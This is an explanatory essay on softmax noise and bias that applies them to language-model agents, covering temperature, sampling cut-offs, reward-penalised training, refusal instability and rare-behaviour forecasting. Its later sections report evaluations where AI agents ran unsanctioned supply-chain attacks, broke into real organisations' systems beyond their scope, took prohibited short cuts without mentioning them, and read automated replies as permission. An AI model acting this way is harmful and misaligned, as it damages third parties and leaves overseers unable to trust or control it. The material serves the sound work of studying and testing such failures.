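Softmax slips are random and become much rarer as the loss grows. Lapses are also random, but equally common at any stakes. A bias pushes choices in the same direction each time a situation recurs, and higher stakes may barely weaken it, as with the reasoning errors of the students in Nairobi. To distinguish the three, an observer therefore needs to see someone face the same decision more than once and at more than one level of stakes.

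The alien's detours show how quickly repeated behavior can change an observer's beliefs. Suppose the alien's precision is 2, a detour adds two steps, and the observer starts with a 0.1% probability that the alien wants to visit a particular square. Each detour through that square is about 55 times as likely if the alien wants to visit it as if it doesn't.

| Detours in a row through the same square | Probability that the alien wants to go there |
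|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 99.4% |

Three detours through three different squares would suggest that the alien's precision is lower than 2, and would not support any single destination. If all three detours went through the same square, the alien would probably have a reason to go there.

This test is less reliable when an error hardly matters. The hiker beside the hill turns back 45% of the time at α = 1, so three retreats from the same square would not be unusual. Repetition is informative only if the observer knows from other decisions that the person would rarely make that error by chance.

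Random noise can also shift the average choice in one direction, even when each source of noise is symmetric. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* gives the example of a person choosing between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Their attitude to risk varies evenly around a typical value that favours the sure $5, so they prefer the sure $5 on 60% of occasions. When random response errors are added, they choose the gamble 53% of the time. When they prefer the sure $5, the margin is always small, so errors are common. When they prefer the gamble, the margin can be wide, and they seldom choose against it. An observer who takes the majority choice as the true preference would wrongly conclude that this person usually prefers the gamble.

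When choices are ambiguous, other evidence can help. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports that people can learn about others' social preferences from how quickly they decide. An observer who sees a hiker hesitate before stepping off might likewise learn something that the step alone doesn't reveal, though the study didn't involve physical hazards.

An observer also can't tell from repetition alone whether the recurring cause is a desire or a false belief. A hiker with a wrong map and a hiker who wants to reach the bottom will both leave the path at the same place every time. The observer can tell them apart by correcting the map, since only the first hiker then has a reason to stay on the path.

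## Language-model agents and sampled actions

A language model also uses the softmax formula, but to choose text. It computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The formula converts these scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If other software carries out commands in the text, the system is a language-model agent.

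With z for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of drawing a token is

P(token) = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z ÷ T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The precision α is therefore 1/T. At T = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding.

The scores take the place of expected utilities in the formula, but they are not utilities. The first stage of training adjusts them until the probabilities match how often each token follows similar text in a huge body of writing. After "The hiker lost her footing and", the token "fell" gets a high score because writers often continue that way, not because falling is a good outcome. At T = 1, sampling from such a model reproduces the variety of its training text. Calling the rarer continuations errors requires a further assumption, as it did for the woman who divided her evenings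 between two bars.

Lowering the temperature makes an agent safer only where it already favours the safe option. If one token commits the agent to a dangerous action and the only alternative commits it to a safe one, lowering the temperature makes the dangerous action less likely when the safe token is already more probable, but more likely when the dangerous token is.

| Chance of the dangerous token at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0 |
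|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 80% | 67% | 94% | 100% |

Most actions take many tokens, and the temperature applies to each token separately. Suppose an agent writes a safe command 40% of the time, always in the same words. The other 60% of the time, it writes a dangerous command in one of three equally likely wordings, which all begin with the same token. The safe command is the most likely single text, since each dangerous wording has a probability of only 20%. But greedy decoding starts the dangerous command, because it compares only the first tokens, and the dangerous one has a probability of 60%. If the three wordings began with different tokens, greedy decoding would choose the safe command. A temperature setting therefore doesn't translate into a precision for whole actions.

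### The tail of the vocabulary

A large vocabulary makes softmax sampling more likely to produce an odd token. Suppose one token scores 15 units higher than each of 50,000 others. At temperature T = 1, each of the others is only exp(−15), or about 0.0000003, times as likely as the best, but together they hold about 1.5% of the probability. A 100-token reply would then contain at least one of them 78% of the time. At T = 0.7 their combined share falls to 0.0025%, and at T = 1.5 it rises to 69%.

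Cut-off sampling removes this tail before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only the best token, because that token alone has 98.5% of the probability.

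A cut-off works like the masks described earlier, except that it removes actions for being unlikely instead of dangerous. With p = 0.95, it removes a dangerous token with a 4% chance if the best token has the other 96%, but leaves a dangerous token's 10% chance unchanged if the best token has 90%. Cut-offs therefore work well against unlikely tokens, but they do nothing about a harmful action that the model is fairly likely to take.

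### Training with a penalty

Softmax choice also appears in a later stage of training, and there the quantity in the exponent is closer to a utility. Developers score a model's responses, using human ratings or automatic tests, and adjust the model to earn higher scores. To stop it from drifting too far, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. If p₀(y) is the reference model's probability of response y, r(y) is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, the new probabilities p should maximise

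Σ p(y) × r(y) − λ × Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y))

This is Ortega and Braun's problem with λ in place of 1/α, so the candidate for its solution has the same form:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ λ) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ λ) over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = λ × ln(p*(y) ÷ p₀(y)) + λ × ln Z

Putting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

λ × ln Z − λ × Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ p*(y))

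The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum.

The precision here is 1/λ, measured per unit of reward, and it applies to whole responses. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response 10% of the time and a good one otherwise, and the good one earns 5 more units of reward. Training to the optimum with λ = 1 lowers the chance of the bad response to 0.075%, while λ = 5 lowers it only to 3.9%. No positive λ brings it to zero, just as no finite α did for the hiker. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but real training stops short of it.

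The formula protects against harm only if the reward penalizes the harm. Suppose the reference model takes a forbidden short cut 0.1% of the time, and a flawed test gives the short cut a reward 5 higher than an honest failure. With λ = 1, the optimal policy takes the short cut 13% of the time. Halving λ to 0.5 doubles the precision and raises that share to 96%. Higher precision increases the harm here because the training objective rewards the short cut.

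To test the effect of such training, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged exploiting flaws in the scoring, then placed it in a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models attacked. The simulation was deliberately easy, so the result reflects willingness to attack more than skill. It is good evidence that training can move a harmful course of action from the tail of the distribution to its middle.

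### Refusals at different temperatures

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how temperature affects refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four small models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed between the five attempts.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
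|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some labels changed even at T = 0, where the software makes no random draw. Larsen attributes this to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent labelling. Inconsistent labelling alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5. Part of every figure in the table may therefore not reflect the models' choices.

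More changes did not lead to more harm. Full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0%, although it should become more common as the temperature rises if refusal is the favoured response and compliance is a slip. Larsen suggests that random draws also make replies less coherent, so some fail to answer the request. Noise can start a harmful answer, but it can also ruin one, because the answer depends on many draws.

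The changes were concentrated in borderline cases. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. This fits the softmax rule, which produces the most reversals when the alternatives have similar scores. However, Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and 15 is a small sample. All four models are very small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the leading systems behave.

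Testers should repeat each test, because a single response does not always match the verdict from many samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched 98.7% of the time at T = 0 but only 90.3% at T = 1.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Even repeated tests can miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from much smaller tests. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand, so the probability is more informative than the refusals alone.

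The method then asks how high the elicitation probability is for the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel-like tail. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line, which implies

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

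for two constants C and k. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in ten thousand. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula predicts that it will fall by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

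| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query, roughly |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Here the Gumbel distribution describes how much the danger varies from one query to another, and not the random errors in one agent's choice.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and two base models. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be calculated directly from the token probabilities. From 900 queries, they forecast the worst result among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten.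 If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

An alternative method that assumed normally distributed scores did worse than the Gumbel method, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. In a smaller test that counted harmful responses among actual samples, the Gumbel method's average error was 0.17 powers of ten.

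The forecasts rely on later queries resembling the test queries, which will no longer be true if attackers learn what works. The study's largest deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of its smallest tests, and far smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives.

In a second experiment, closer to the agent setting, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and gave it questions with two possible actions. One of the two increased the model's power, kept it from being shut down or moved its data elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the rival method. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may differ from what an agent does in an open-ended task.

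In this experiment, a set of instructions counted as inducing a bad choice if the model made that choice with a probability above one half. Greedy decoding would select the same choice, so it is not a result of sampling noise, even if only one set of instructions in 50,000 produces it. Similarly, an average error rate of 1% can mean that a model errs on 1% of attempts at every task, or on every attempt at 1% of tasks. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at the same task.

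### An attack that nobody requested

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, and no live systems were involved. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI stated in the instructions that only listed, local systems were in scope.

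OpenAI's own evaluations, however, found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of the simulations, Astra committed 34 serious violations in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and Sol committed 73.

The two sets of results count different things, so both can be right, but they are hard to explain if each model has a fixed noise level. If Astra's choices were simply noisier than Sol's, it should have done worse in both settings. It did worse in one and better in the other, which suggests that the models favour different actions in different situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

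A long attack is further evidence against noise as the cause. Suppose a harmful course of action takes twenty steps. If each step is an independent slip with a probability of 1%, the chance of all twenty is 10⁻⁴⁰. If the model instead assigns each step a probability of 90%, the chance is about 12%. The comparison is needed because any exact sequence of twenty steps may be improbable, even a harmless one.

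There is also no reason to expect random errors to help with the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, and that Sol attempted it in 12.6% of tests. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A model's failure to mention a forbidden step in its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the step was an accident.

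Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An attack that follows a request for permission is hard to explain as a chance result of sampling one action. Help Net Security also reports AISI's main reservation, that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

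### When one slip leads to another

Every token a language-model agent writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next scores. One unlikely step can therefore make the following steps likely, which the calculation with twenty independent slips leaves out. If the first harmful step has a probability of 1% and each of the other nineteen has a probability of 95% once the previous one has happened, the chance of all twenty is about 0.4%. In a large deployment, this would still happen many times.

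This account can reproduce AISI's figures. Suppose a run contains 100 decisions at which an attack could start, and every attack that starts is completed. A slip probability of about 0.35% per decision then gives Astra's completion rate of 29.2%, and about 0.065% gives Sol's 6.3%. The completion rate alone therefore can't show whether the attacks started by accident.

Anthropic found direct evidence that a model's earlier steps make it more likely to continue on the same course. The evidence came from an investigation of incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Anthropic replayed the record of Claude Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only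 the named systems were in scope.

| Turns by the model between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity cancelled more than half the effect of a clear instruction. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It supports the second half of the argument, that harmful steps follow easily from one another, but does not show whether the first harmful step was an accident.

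### Drawing the step again

To test whether a step was a slip, an investigator can restore the text just before it and sample the next step many times. A slip should rarely happen again. The original step is a biased sample because investigators usually examine a run after something went wrong, but the new samples don't have this bias.

Anthropic resampled from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, and the model held back in only about 23% of the new samples. Claude Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% when resampled from the point where it first discovered a real company's system. Going ahead was the usual outcome in both situations, so softmax noise is a poor explanation for either step.

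The earlier text may have contributed, since Mythos 5 had already left its intended environment by that point. An investigator can look for an earlier accident by repeating the test from earlier and earlier steps. If 80% of the replays from step 60 end in harm but only 2% of those from step 30 do, something unlikely happened between those steps. If the rate is high from the start of the task, the harm can be explained without an accident.

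An unreleased Claude model broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within twenty stretches about 68% of the time. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

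A model may repeat a harmful action in many replays because it holds a false belief, so a high repeat rate doesn't show harmful intent. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. With the text unchanged, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The model's behaviour apparently depended on whether it had reason to think the attack was authorised.

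Correcting the model's beliefs about its environment worked less well for Mythos 5. In one test, adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that they might be from about 11% to 88%, but its actions barely changed. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original approach, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. The replays used simulated responses, and other models graded the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

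A second test is to change the temperature. The next table combines this test with resampling, using invented probabilities and treating each step as a single draw between two options.

| Explanation | Harmful first step, drawn again at T = 1 | The same at T = 0.5 | Next harmful step, once the first has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| One slip, then momentum | 1% | 0.01% | 95% |
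| Settled disposition in this situation | 80% | 94% | 95% |

An investigator can check the last column by inserting the harmful first step into runs that had gone well and seeing whether the model continues or corrects itself. If the model continues, preventing the first step and interrupting the agent soon after it both matter a great deal.

A disposition is much easier to detect than a slip. With ten new draws, an investigator can almost always tell an 80% chance from a 1% chance. Showing that a 1% slip has become rarer at a lower temperature would take about 300 draws without a repeat, and each draw may itself be a long sequence of tokens. Changing the temperature also changes everything else the agent writes, including its reasoning before the step, so the test isolates the step best when the investigator keeps the earlier text fixed and changes the temperature only from that point on.
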